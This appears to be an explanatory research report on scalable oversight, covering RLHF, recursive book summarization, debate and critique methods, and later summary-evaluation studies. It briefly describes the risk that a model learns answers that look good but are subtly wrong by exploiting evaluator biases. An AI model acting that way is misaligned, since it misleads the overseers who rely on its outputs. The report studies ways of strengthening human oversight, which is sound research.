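# Recursive decomposition and model-written critiques as aids to human evaluators

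## Why human evaluation was expected to become a bottleneck, 2016 to 2020

Recursive decomposition and model-written critiques are two ways of using AI models to help people judge the output of other AI models. Recursive decomposition repeatedly splits a long task into parts until each is small enough for a person to do or judge. A critique is a written comment that points out a flaw in an answer, and a person can check the comment without having found the flaw themselves. OpenAI tried decomposition on summaries of whole books in 2021, then critiques on short summaries in 2022 and on code in 2024. Other groups have since tested and used both. Interest in these methods arose because an important part of language models' training depends on human judgements, and some answers take a person hours, or special expertise, to judge.

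### How human judgements train a model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. This makes it fluent but not necessarily useful, so developers train it further with help from people. People can write demonstrations, which are examples of the desired output for the model to imitate. They can also make comparisons, judging which of two outputs is better. This report calls the people who make such judgements evaluators, though the literature also calls them labelers, raters, contractors or judges.

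Comparisons are useful where people can recognize good work but could not produce it themselves. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which clip was better. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. Experiments needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time, although the systems trained for far longer than anyone could have watched.

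The economy came from a reward model, which is a model trained on human judgements to predict which output people would prefer. It gives every output a number, r, and its designers assume that the numbers relate to people's choices like this:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and two points to 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the evaluators' choices. The reward model can then score new outputs without a human evaluator, and the main model learns by trial and error to produce outputs that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

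Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the method to short summaries of Reddit posts and released 64,832 comparisons. People preferred the summaries of their smaller RLHF model to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only on demonstrations. The team also reduced the reward when the model's behavior moved far from where it started, partly because a reward model is less reliable on outputs unlike those it was trained on.

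A reward model learns what evaluators choose, which may not be what the developers wanted. In an earlier summarization project, evaluators had rewarded summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor. To avoid a repeat, Stiennon and colleagues gave evaluators detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular individual feedback. Evaluators then agreed with researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons, and researchers agreed with one another on 73%. These rates are respectable, but people still disagreed on about a quarter of the comparisons, even though the summaries were under 48 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one).

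### When an answer takes hours to check

Longer work makes all of this more expensive. If each of those 64,832 comparisons had required six hours of reading, about what a novel might take, the dataset would have taken nearly 200 years of labor at 2,000 working hours a year. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) estimated that each of its data points would cost over 50 times more if a person had to read the whole book. It also gave the example of a model that summarizes an entire scientific sub-field, where an evaluator would need expertise as well as time.

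Developers can instead measure something easier, such as whether each sentence of the summary is accurate on its own, but training optimizes strongly for whatever is measured. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that if evaluators do not check carefully, a model may learn to write answers that look good but are wrong in ways that exploit human biases. A bad judgement can do more harm than mislabeling one example, because the reward model may generalize from it.

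The name for this problem, scalable oversight, goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) restates the 2016 definition as the problem of using limited human oversight effectively when training AI models to do what people intend. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), by Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, instead emphasizes supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. The older definition is mainly about people's scarce time and the newer one about their insufficient ability, so a method could help with one problem and do little for the other.

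### Three proposals for helping the evaluator

In 2018, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published three related proposals for using models to help the people who supervise models.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification. A person splits a question too hard to answer alone into subquestions, gives these to copies of the current model and combines the replies. The model then trains to give the combined answer directly. This makes it a slightly better assistant, so the person and the copies can answer slightly harder questions in the next round. To compare two designs for a city's transit system, for example, copies of the model might estimate costs, forecast ridership and look for risks, and the person would decide how to weigh the results. The method requires only that a person with several copies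 does somewhat better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues tested it on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, and the model learned them nearly as fast as with ordinary training on correct answers. But a hand-written program split the questions instead of a person, and they said explicitly that the experiments gave no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real tasks.

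*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed recursive reward modeling as a research direction. This method is closer to ordinary RLHF. Evaluators first train a simple assistant using their own unaided judgements. The assistant then helps them judge the output of a more capable model, which may in turn help them judge the next. To train a model that writes fantasy novels, for example, evaluators could score each novel using assistants that summarize the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop. Most educated people could do each of these tasks themselves, so they can judge how well an assistant did it. Leike and colleagues saw two dangers. The assistants' tasks have to cover everything that matters about the novel, because training does not constrain any aspect that no one assesses. They also did not know whether small mistakes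 by one assistant would grow into larger ones further up the chain.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed replacing the assistant with two opponents. Two models answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. For example, when asked where to go on vacation, one model proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the passport for Bali will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow one line of dispute to a point simple enough to settle, rather than compare every destination. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In a mathematical analogy that supports it, a judge limited to quick checks can verify the answers to a far larger class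 of problems by watching two perfect players argue than by inspecting a single player's solution. The paper also reported a simple experiment in which the judge was a neural network that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It identified the digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest and a lying program took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to commit to its lie in advance, the right answer won 88.9% of the time. Irving and colleagues worried that human judges might favor arguments for what they already believe, or lose track of a long dispute even if they could check every step. Formal tests with human judges came later.

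All three thus had almost no evidence from people at work. Adoption has also been slow. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, there was still no documented case in October 2026 of a frontier lab using scalable oversight protocols in production.

### What the proposals take for granted

All three depend on the help being easier to judge than the original task. Saunders and colleagues later made this assumption explicit, using the example of a bug in a computer program. A programmer may have to read thousands of lines to find a bug, but can confirm a reported one by going to the line in question and running the input that is supposed to fail, so even a weak evaluator could supervise a bug-finder.

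Now suppose that the assistant reports that the program has no bugs. The evaluator has no specific line to check, so confirming the report takes the same search as before. Leike and colleagues noted a similar exception to their own version of the assumption, that evaluating a result is easier than producing it. The exception was yes-or-no questions, where a bare "yes" gives the evaluator nothing to check. They thought that asking for an explanation would make evaluation easier again. This probably works when the explanation contains a mistake that the evaluator can identify. It is less clear that it works when the explanation leaves something out, and omissions turned out to be a problem in the first trial described below.

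### Two early trials with people

The research organization Ought (2020) tested whether people could judge an argument correctly when each person saw only one step. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, experts read movie reviews by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about each. Some claims were true and some false, and the expert had to be at least 90% sure which. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and the subclaims with short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Judges who had not read the review then rated how likely a single step was to hold. The procedure accepted a claim only if every step passed.

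The analysis covered 2,722 judgements and 49 of these arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. When judges saw only the claim, the procedure classified 55% of claims correctly. Supporting quotations raised this to 65%, and the full argument with subclaims to 69%. With the full argument, the procedure accepted only one false claim but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones.

These percentages overstate how well the method worked. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, so the result depended on how Ought combined their ratings, and Ought chose the rule for each condition after seeing the data. Other rules lowered accuracy to 59% or 55%. Ought also could not show that subclaims improved on quotations alone. Under one plausible rule, the procedure accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases judges had failed to notice that key evidence was missing. One argument held that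 a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement reach the world. Its subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it was spreading. But the reviewer was glad because of the film's art, and no single quotation could reveal this gap in the argument.

Each task was small, but the full arguments took 1,552 judgements, about 32 per claim, to settle questions about reviews roughly a page long. Splitting up a task does not by itself save labor, and Ought's aim was instead to measure accuracy under limited context.

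The other trial, reported in *Generating Fact Checking Briefs* (Fan, Piktus and colleagues, 2020), did measure time. Participants received background notes, called briefs, before checking a factual claim. The most useful kind broke the claim into about three questions and answered each. For the claim that Social Security was basically invented at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, the questions were what Social Security is, when Franklin Roosevelt introduced it and who invented it. People wrote some of the briefs. For others, a model wrote the questions, searched the web and composed the answers. Paid crowdworkers judged 500 claims, in three repeated trials, and graduate-student volunteers judged 100. Everyone had a search bar, and professional fact checkers' verdicts served as the correct answers.

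Crowdworkers were 10% more accurate with question-and-answer briefs than with the search bar alone, and their average time fell from 8.8 minutes to around seven. Volunteers gained 4% in accuracy and worked about 20% faster. Human-written briefs helped more than model-written ones, while a plain passage from Wikipedia did not improve accuracy. This is better evidence than Ought's because it covers more cases and directly compares aided with unaided work. Worryingly, about 45% of crowdworkers who received a human-written brief never used the search bar, although those who skipped it were less accurate. People also could not tell when they needed to look further, since they were only 4% more accurate on claims they had called easy.

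### Time, accuracy and reach

Evaluators had different tasks in the two trials, and later studies differ even more, so it helps to compare them all on the same three measures.

Time per judgement is the human time one verdict takes. It should include time spent reading the help and, when several people judge parts of one answer, the time all of them spend. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the ground truth, a correct answer established independently of the evaluator being tested. Agreement among evaluators is a weaker standard, because people can share a mistake. Ought's ground truth was the opinion of experts who had read the whole review, which was independent of the judges but could still be wrong. Reach is the extent to which a gain persists on harder tasks, in other domains, and with answers from better trained models. Fan and colleagues' results give an early hint of why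 reach matters. Their volunteers were more accurate to begin with and spent about twice as long on each claim as the crowdworkers, and they gained less from the briefs.

Critiques can save an evaluator time but reduce accuracy, or improve accuracy but take more time. In an invented example, an evaluator checks 100 summaries, 20 of which contain a serious error. Working alone, the evaluator spends ten minutes on each summary, catches 16 of the errors and rejects no sound summaries, so 96 verdicts are right. A model then supplies critiques that identify 12 of the 20 errors. Reading only the critiques, the evaluator spends four minutes on each summary and catches those 12. Only 92 verdicts are now right, and the number of missed errors has doubled from four to eight. A colleague who reads each summary before its critique spends 13 minutes on each, longer than the first evaluator took alone,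 but catches 18 errors.

Spending the saved time on more summaries would not help the hurried evaluator catch the eight missed errors, because the critiques overlook errors of that kind. A reward model trained on these verdicts would learn not to penalize such errors.

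## Summarizing whole books by splitting them into parts, 2021

In September 2021 OpenAI presented a model that summarized entire novels, although the evaluators who supervised its training had not read the novels in full. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* called the project the "first large-scale empirical work on scaling alignment techniques", meaning ways of making models act as people intend that still work when tasks become hard to judge. The model's summaries were usually worse than human ones. Wu and colleagues also recorded how long evaluators took on each kind of task, which makes it possible to work out when splitting a task saves human time and when it adds to it.

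### How the method divides a book

Wu and colleagues chose narrative fiction because they believed it was the hardest kind of book to summarize. A typical sentence in a novel describes one small event, so a program cannot make a good summary by picking out a few important sentences. The training books averaged over 100,000 words, but the project's GPT-3 models could take in only 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) at once, so even a single chapter was often too long.

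Their general approach to a hard task is to break it into simpler tasks, then use the answers to those subtasks to respond to the original task. For example, a model writing a report on climate change interventions might generate the subtask of listing the most promising ones and, for that list, the subtask of assessing how effective it is to reduce food waste. Choosing good subtasks is itself difficult. For books, the researchers used a simple program to choose them, so the model only had to learn to summarize.

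If a text is short enough, the model summarizes it. If it is too long, the program cuts it into pieces of similar length and repeats the procedure on each piece. The program then joins the summaries of the pieces in order, and the model summarizes the result. A task on the original text is called a leaf task, and a task on the outputs of lower tasks is called a composition task. The program tries to cut at chapter boundaries and blank lines. It places the cuts partly at random, and different cuts can produce noticeably different summaries of the same book.

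A passage from the middle of a novel may make little sense alone, because the reader does not know who "she" is or why she is angry. The model therefore also receives as many of its own summaries of the preceding passages as fit in its input. For instance, when it summarizes pages 5 and 6, it receives the full text of those pages and its latest summaries of pages 1 to 4. Wu and colleagues also tried including some of the earlier text itself, but this worked less well because the models had too little room for it.

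Each of these tasks is to write a new summary from some text and earlier summaries, so one model could do them all. The team first tried separate models for the two lowest levels, but found that a shared model worked better and used a single model from then on.

Iterated amplification had proposed that a person decide how to split each question. Here a program did the splitting, so the project tested less than that proposal. A novel is also unusually easy to split because its text comes in order and every part needs the same treatment, whereas a report on climate change has no such obvious places to cut.

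### One book, from 200 passages to a single summary

An average book in the project had four levels of tasks:

| Level | Tasks | What the model summarizes | Length limit for each summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves | About 200 | About 600 tokens of the book | 128 tokens |
| Second | About 20 | 10 to 13 leaf summaries | 192 tokens |
| Third | About 3 | Up to 8 second-level summaries | 384 tokens |
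| Top | 1 | The third-level summaries | 384 tokens |

The count of three tasks at the third level is inferred from the other figures, since 20 summaries in groups of up to eight make about three groups. The total is then about 224 tasks, 24 of which are composition tasks.

Each summary is meant to be five to ten times shorter than the text it summarizes. A leaf passage is about 450 words, and its summary is a short paragraph. A second-level task covers at least 6,000 tokens of the book, roughly a chapter. In the last task, the model combines about three summaries into one. At their maximum length, the three total about 1,150 tokens, or 1% of the book's 120,000. Someone judging the final summary against this input reads fewer than 1,000 words.

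Shorter texts need fewer levels. Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books* gives the word counts for *Romeo and Juliet*, one of OpenAI's published examples. The model reduced the play's 25,433 words to 72 leaf summaries totaling 5,809 words, then to seven summaries totaling 692 words, and then to one 116-word summary.

For a much longer book, the program makes more pieces and may add a level of summaries, but no single task becomes longer. The method can therefore handle books longer than any in its training data, and evaluators would not have to read more for each judgement. However, each added level condenses the text again, which can lose more details from the original.

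### Training on part of the tree

Training largely followed the procedure that Stiennon and colleagues had used for Reddit posts, with many of the same evaluators. After learning from demonstrations, the model went through many rounds of RLHF.

Unlike a Reddit post, the input to a composition task does not exist until someone or something has summarized the lower passages. Wu and colleagues considered it prohibitively expensive to have people write those summaries, so they had their best current model do it. They then picked one task from the tree and asked a person to write a summary for it or to compare two summaries by the model.

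Early in training, a model writes poor leaf summaries, and judging attempts to combine them would waste evaluators' time. Wu and colleagues therefore began with only the first 10 to 13 passages of each book. When the summaries of these passages looked reasonable, they added the second-level task of combining those summaries. They called the passages and the task above them the first subtree. Later, they trained on tasks from the whole book. They had no fixed rule for moving on, and did so when the summaries seemed good enough.

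The first subtree covers about 6% of an average book. Models trained only on first subtrees could summarize whole books about as well as models trained on the full tree. This suggests that people could have skipped the later parts of the tree without much loss, but Wu and colleagues could not explain why the extra training didn't help and did not rule out a bug.

When training covered the whole tree, the team chose a level at random and then a task within it. If it had chosen equally among all the tasks, about nine in ten of those chosen would have been leaves, so people would rarely have judged a summary of a long stretch of the book.

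The model also received a separate reward for each task. A leaf summary's score depended only on how well it summarized its passage, not on how it affected the task above. Evaluators could therefore judge it without knowing the rest of the novel, but the training gave the model no direct reason to keep a small detail that becomes important 200 pages later.

A single round of RLHF trained the model on as many as 200,000 tasks, all scored by the reward model. At one point, the model strongly favored summaries that began by saying that some character "reflects". For this reason, each new round started from the latest model trained on demonstrations rather than the model from the previous round.

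### How long the tasks took

Wu and colleagues estimated that, for a leaf task, a person needed 2.5 minutes to read the passage, then 4 minutes to write a summary or 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries. A demonstration therefore took 6.5 minutes and a single comparison took 4 minutes.

Reading took more than half the time of a comparison, so Wu and colleagues usually had an evaluator read one passage and three summaries of it, then compare each pair. This should have reduced the time per comparison to 2.3 minutes, but it fell to 1.8, making comparisons over three times as fast as demonstrations. One likely reason for the extra drop is that an evaluator who prefers A to B and B to C has little left to decide about A and C. The team also considered having one person write several summaries of the same passage as demonstrations, but soon gave up the idea because they expected the summaries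 to be too similar to be worth collecting.

The same pattern held at higher levels, where a demonstration generally took 10 to 15 minutes, as did a set of three comparisons.

Comparisons are faster to make than demonstrations, but a comparison indicates only which of two summaries is better, whereas a demonstration provides every word of a good one. To test whether a model learns enough from comparisons, Wu and colleagues trained versions of a smaller model on the first leaves, using different mixtures of demonstrations and comparisons. A model trained on 5,000 of each did about as well as one trained on 10,000 demonstrations. A model trained on 10,000 of each clearly outperformed one trained on 20,000 demonstrations.

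At 6.5 minutes per demonstration and 1.8 per comparison, the first mixture took about 690 hours of human work and the 10,000 demonstrations took about 1,080. In the larger test, the mixture took about 1,380 hours and the demonstrations about 2,170. Comparisons saved over a third of the time in both tests, and in the larger one they also produced a better model. This saving is separate from any from splitting the book, because evaluators could also compare several summaries after reading an undivided text once.

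To save more time, evaluators usually worked through the first leaves of a book in one sitting, so they already knew the story so far and did not have to read the earlier summaries each time. But they had read the full text of the earlier passages, while the model had only summaries of them. An evaluator could therefore mark down a summary for leaving out something that was not in the model's input. Wu and colleagues later listed this arrangement among their mistakes.

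The timings cover only the main tasks. A second evaluator often gave detailed feedback on finished work, and the first could reply. These checks probably improved the judgements, but a full count of human time would have to include them.

### What "over 50 times" compares

Evaluators took over 12 hours on average to read a full book and over an hour more to summarize it. The estimate that whole-book data would cost over 50 times more comes from these figures. It is cautious as a measure of the difference in time, since thirteen hours is 52 times as long as a 15-minute task from the tree, 78 times as long as a 10-minute one, and 120 times as long as a 6.5-minute leaf demonstration.

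The saving is per label, where a label is one demonstration or one comparison. Wu and colleagues calculated that the human time spent on 100,000 labels would have been enough for summaries of at most 2,000 distinct books. But a summary of a whole novel contains information that a summary of one passage does not, such as which events mattered in the end. These figures do not measure how many passage labels are worth one whole-book label, so they cannot establish that splitting books reduced the human time needed to train an equally good model by a factor of 50.

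Nobody tested the alternative. At 13 hours each, 2,000 books would take 26,000 hours, or 13 years of full-time work for one person. Wu and colleagues also thought training on whole books with straightforward methods would probably have failed, because a model would have had to learn which parts of a very long text each statement in a summary came from. Their models also could not take in a whole book.

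Having each reader write several summaries of the same book might also have been cheaper. Someone who has spent 12 hours on a novel can write a second summary in only another hour. Wu and colleagues recognized this, but found it difficult to get contractors to write several distinct summaries of the same book. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *SQuALITY*, later managed it with science fiction stories of 3,000 to 6,000 words by having each writer summarize the plot and then write four more summaries, each answering a different question about a particular aspect of the story. Reading took 20 to 40 minutes, and the whole job took 40 to 120 minutes. The writers then reviewed 15 summaries of the same story by others in another 20 to 30 minutes, since they did not need to reread the whole story.

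If one reading of a novel could serve for five summaries in this way, each summary would take about 3.4 hours, which is about 14 times as long as a 15-minute task, rather than 52 times. Splitting would still have a large advantage. The true figure may lie between 14 and 52, because five summaries of one novel would probably teach a model less than summaries of five different novels.

### Why splitting alone would take longer

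The timings behind the 50-fold figure imply that dividing a book among many people increases the total work. If people wrote every summary in an average tree, the 200 leaf tasks would take 6.5 minutes each, or nearly 22 hours altogether. The 24 composition tasks, at about 12.5 minutes each, would add another five hours. The total is about 27 hours, twice the 13 that one person needs to read the book and summarize it.

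The tree takes so long mainly because of the time spent writing summaries. At 2.5 minutes each, the 200 passages take a little over eight hours to read, which is less than the time recorded for a full book, though the books may have differed in length. Writing the leaf summaries takes over 13 more hours, and they are needed only as input to the next level. Ought's experiment on movie reviews had a similar overhead.

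Even if people checked summaries instead of writing them, a single 4-minute comparison at every leaf would take over 13 hours, not counting the composition tasks. Splitting the book would let many people share the work, and no one would need to remember a whole novel, but it would not reduce the total number of hours.

The method saves time because a model writes nearly all the summaries and people judge only a small sample of them. An evaluator can compare summaries of an entire book in 10 to 15 minutes because the model has already written about 223 lower-level summaries, most of which no person has checked. Checking them all would take up the time the method is meant to save, so the evaluator has to trust them, mainly on the basis that the model did well on the same kind of task during training.

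### Judging summaries against other summaries

Evaluators assessed whether a summary covered the important information, was accurate and made sense on its own. At higher levels they also considered whether it described larger themes instead of listing events. To avoid favoring long summaries, they judged how well each one used its length, so a 100-token summary could beat a 200-token one.

They judged all this against the model's immediate input, which was the passage from the book for a leaf task and the summaries from the level below for a composition task, even if those summaries were wrong. Wu and colleagues described this as treating the model's summaries as ground truth, though in a much weaker sense.

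Suppose a leaf summary states that a woman inherits a house, when in the novel her uncle only promises it to her. The model then writes two summaries of the whole chapter, one that mentions the inheritance and one that leaves it out. An evaluator who sees only the leaf summaries would reasonably prefer the first, because an inheritance seems important. The evaluator has followed the rules of the task, but the preferred summary is wrong about the book, and the reward model still learns from that judgment.

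Evaluators can sometimes tell that something has gone wrong because the input is muddled. The team asked evaluators to rate the coherence of the summaries they were given as input, and found that they agreed with one another less when those summaries were less coherent. Poor work at the bottom of the tree thus makes judgements higher up less consistent. An error that reads smoothly, like the inheritance, is harder to notice and would not necessarily cause disagreement.

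Wu and colleagues found another approach appealing, in which an evaluator would judge each summary against the whole part of the book it was supposed to cover. The evaluator would use the lower summaries as a guide and consult the original text when those summaries were confusing or contradictory. The score for the top summary would then reflect how well it represented the book. They thought this would work especially well if the model could also answer the evaluator's questions.

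They decided against it because the models had little room for extra text, the software would have been more complicated, and the evaluators' task would have become somewhat harder. The extra time might have been modest if evaluators knew when and where to look. Reading one 600-token passage takes about 2.5 minutes, which would add a fifth to a 12.5-minute task. An evaluator who noticed contradictions in a muddled summary would search the text, but would see nothing about the inheritance that prompted a check.

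Later models can take in much more text, which removes the first of these obstacles. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) tested giving a model supporting text from the original when it combines summaries, which makes the inputs longer. This helps the model write a more faithful summary, but evaluators would need the same access to the source to judge whether the summary is faithful.

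OpenAI's accounts emphasized convenience. In 2021 it reported that chapter summaries saved evaluators time compared with reading the source, and in 2022 it wrote that people who had these summaries found it "much easier" to evaluate a book summary. The timings support both statements, but they cannot show whether people who read only the chapter summaries reached the same judgments as people who had read the book.

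### The cost of checking the final summaries

To evaluate the final summaries, Wu and colleagues needed people to read whole books, which their training method had avoided. They chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the website Goodreads, which were too recent for the models to have seen in training. Two evaluators read each book, wrote their own summaries, and then rated the models' summaries and each other's.

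The 80 readings took over 12 hours each, or at least 960 hours in total, and writing the summaries took at least 80 more. This is about half a year of full-time work, not counting time spent on rating. The same time would have been enough for roughly 5,000 of the 12.5-minute tasks from the tree.

Readers could rate many summaries after reading a book once. For Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*, they rated 15 summaries by versions of the larger model alone. Even so, the amount of reading required limited what the team could test. Researchers would normally use a separate set of books to choose how much randomness a model should use when writing, but that would have required more reading. For the models trained only on demonstrations, Wu and colleagues instead tried three settings on the 40 test books and reported the results from the best one, which may slightly overstate those models'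 performance.

Checking a book summary remained slow in later research. In *FABLES* (2024), annotators had a searchable copy of the book and a list of claims to check, and a session took about 1.5 to 2.5 hours. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* cites a cost of $200 to $250 per book for ten hours of such work, excluding the time to read the book. Its human evaluation covered summaries of only one book because hiring several people to read more books would have been too expensive.

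## How accurate the book summaries were, and later uses of splitting, 2021 to 2026

The evaluators who had read the 40 books rated each summary from 1 to 7. They gave a 6 to over 5% of the best model's summaries and a 5 to over 15%. Some human-written summaries received the same scores, but on average the model's summaries scored well below the human ones. The evaluators agreed nearly 80% of the time on the relative quality of the model's summaries, so the ratings reflect more than individual taste. Wu and colleagues found that the larger model wrote much better book summaries after RLHF than after training on demonstrations alone, while the smaller model gained less.

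The summaries often read like lists of events and could omit important parts of a book. For Barack Obama's *A Promised Land*, the RLHF model's best-rated summary begins with Obama winning the presidency in 2008. It leaves out his childhood, marriage and campaign, which the best human summary covers. A summary by a version trained only on demonstrations mentions someone called Laura with aggressive breast cancer, doesn't explain who she is, and then moves on to American policy in the Middle East.

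### Why good parts made a weaker whole

Evaluators rated whole-book summaries lower than the output of any single task in the tree. Wu and colleagues expected this because errors from every level end up in the final summary, and someone who has read the book counts all of them.

Small losses at each level can therefore compound into a large one. If each of four levels kept 90% of the points that belong in the final summary, only about 66% of those points would reach it, even though evaluators would see good work at every level.

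Wu and colleagues also gave the summaries to a question-answering model in place of the original books and film scripts. Its answers scored 21.0 out of 100 for overlap with the wording of the correct answers when it used the summaries one level below the top, and 18.5 when it used only the final summary. A shorter text inevitably loses some information, so the lower score does not show whether the final summaries were poorly written or just shorter.

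Other errors begin at the bottom of the tree. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance, but the model was given only the passage and wrote that it was for "her hand in marriage". As with the inheritance in the earlier example, an evaluator higher up the tree would have no reason to doubt this claim.

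Anyone who checks the chapter can see that mistake. Wu and colleagues described a harder case, in which small details scattered through a book suggest growing love or resentment. Each detail is too minor for a chapter summary, so an evaluator would be right to prefer a summary without it. The book summary therefore misses the theme, even though nobody judged wrongly. More careful work on each part would not help, just as no single quotation could reveal the gap in Ought's argument about the political film.

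Full-tree training, which added more training on the upper levels, brought no gain, and the last full-tree version of the larger model was noticeably worse than the one before. One possible reason is that input at the upper levels was less coherent, which made evaluators' judgements noisier. Another is that leaf tasks made up only about a third of the tasks in this stage of RLHF, far below their share in a real book. The best full-tree model did better on higher tasks than the first-subtree model but worse on lower ones. However, the last version was worse at every level, so the shortage of leaf tasks is a less convincing explanation. Extra training on leaf tasks generally improved the summaries one level up.

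All these ratings measure the quality of the model's summaries. Wu and colleagues never tested whether decomposition helped evaluators judge a whole book's summary more accurately. They could have asked two groups to compare the same pairs of book summaries, one group that had read the book and one that had seen only the lower-level summaries, and counted how often the two groups made the same choice. The rate at which readers of the book agreed with one another would have shown how much agreement to expect between the groups.

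RLHF improved the summaries, which is indirect evidence that the human judgements were useful, since training on random choices would not have done so. But training on first subtrees was enough to get that improvement, so the evidence is mainly about judgements of passages and chapters.

### Book summaries by later models

By 2023, developers could get GPT-4 to follow the tree procedure by prompting it, without collecting any human judgements. In *BooookScore*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared this method, which they called hierarchical merging, with one in which the model works through a book in order and keeps updating a single summary. Four people with proofreading experience marked confusing passages in GPT-4's summaries of 100 new books. They marked 840 problems in the updated summaries and 353 in the merged ones. The most common problem was that a summary mentioned a person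 or event without the necessary context. The proofreaders preferred the merged summaries overall by only 54% to 44%, partly because the updated ones usually had more detail.

This took only about half an hour and $15 per summary, because the proofreaders had not read the books. They could tell when a summary was confusing, but not when a clear statement was false. Chang and colleagues then had GPT-4 look for the same kinds of problems. The proofreaders accepted 78% of the problems GPT-4 marked and 80% of those people had marked. The researchers did not measure how many problems GPT-4 or the proofreaders missed. They estimated that using GPT-4 saved 500 hours of human work.

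Judging accuracy took much longer. For *FABLES*, 14 people checked 130 summaries of 26 books they had already read for pleasure. GPT-4 split each summary into claims, and the readers decided whether each of the 3,158 claims was true to the book. The checking cost $5,200 in total and took about 11 hours per book, or a little over two hours per summary and five minutes per claim, not counting reading the book.

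| Model | Largest piece of book (tokens) | Faithful claims | Unfaithful claims | Summaries criticized for omissions | Summaries criticized for the order of events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 69% | 11% | 65% | 62% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 72% | 11% | 85% | 50% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78% | 5% | 65% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 78% | 8% | 81% | 36% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 91% | 2% | 52% | 33% |

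The remaining claims were only partly supported, or the readers could not verify them. Only five summaries were free of such claims and of unfaithful ones. Omissions were common even in the best model's summaries. A list of a summary's claims does not include what the summary left out, and the readers reported omissions in separate comments on the whole summary.

The books averaged 121,000 tokens, so Claude 3 Opus could process most of them without splitting. It did best, but because it was also a different model, the table doesn't isolate the effect of larger pieces. GPT-4 Turbo used pieces nearly 50 times larger than GPT-4's, yet its claims were no more faithful, and readers criticized more of its summaries for omissions. They complained less often about the order of events in its summaries, which is easier to follow with more of the book in view. The two models that used large pieces tended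 to give too much space to the end of the book.

Chang and colleagues increased the size of the pieces given to Claude 2 from 2,048 to 88,000 tokens. The share of sentences without a coherence problem rose from 79% to 91% in its updated summaries but stayed at about 90% in its merged summaries. Splitting was therefore most useful when a model could take in only a little text at once.

Splitting can still help models with longer context windows if relevant source text is included when the partial summaries are merged. In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, Llama 3.1 models wrote more faithful summaries this way than when they summarized the document in one pass.

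Having the full text does not guarantee a better summary. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compared model-written summaries of 25 well-known books, some written from the text and others from memory. Summaries written from the text usually won, but for *Hamlet*, *Ulysses* and a few other books, those written from memory often did. Models judged the summaries, so this is weaker evidence than the human readers' verdicts in *FABLES*.

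### Checking a summary piece by piece

*FABLES* divided the evaluator's work as well as the model's, but did not test whether that improved the verdicts. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) came closer to testing this by comparing two ways for people to judge the same 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical papers. In one, evaluators rated the faithfulness of a whole summary, and in the other, they gave a yes-or-no verdict on each short unit, often a clause, and the researchers averaged these verdicts.

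Evaluators agreed much more when they judged clauses. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation of their scores for the same story summary fell from 18.5 to 6.8. It fell less for the biomedical papers. Different people judged the story summaries in the two conditions, so differences between the evaluators may explain some of the drop.

Both methods ranked the summarizing systems in the same order. This is reassuring, but Krishna and colleagues had no ground truth to show that the clause scores were more accurate. The average also weighted every clause equally, so an error about a central plot point counted the same as an error about a minor detail.

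Checking every clause of a long summary is laborious, so the researchers tested the effect of having each evaluator judge only a random half of the clauses. The resulting scores put roughly 94% of pairs of summaries in the same order as the full set of judgements did, although evaluators' scores varied more. Half the judgements could therefore be enough to compare summaries, but finding every error would still require checking every clause.

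The accuracy of splitting also depends on the rule for combining the verdicts. *LongNovel* (2026) had models check summaries of novel excerpts for errors, either all at once or in short segments matched to relevant parts of the text. In the split version, a summary passed only if every segment passed, much like Ought's rule for arguments. For excerpts of about 64,000 tokens, splitting reduced DeepSeek-v3's accuracy from 68% to about 51%, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 81% to 83%, a difference of about two summaries in a test of 100.

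The researchers think this is probably because a weaker checker makes more mistakes on each segment, and splitting gives it more chances to make one. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of sound segments, independently of one another, a sound summary with 20 segments would pass every check only 36% of the time. Averaging the verdicts would avoid this problem, but then a single serious error would barely lower the score of a long summary.

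### Grading research with a tree of criteria

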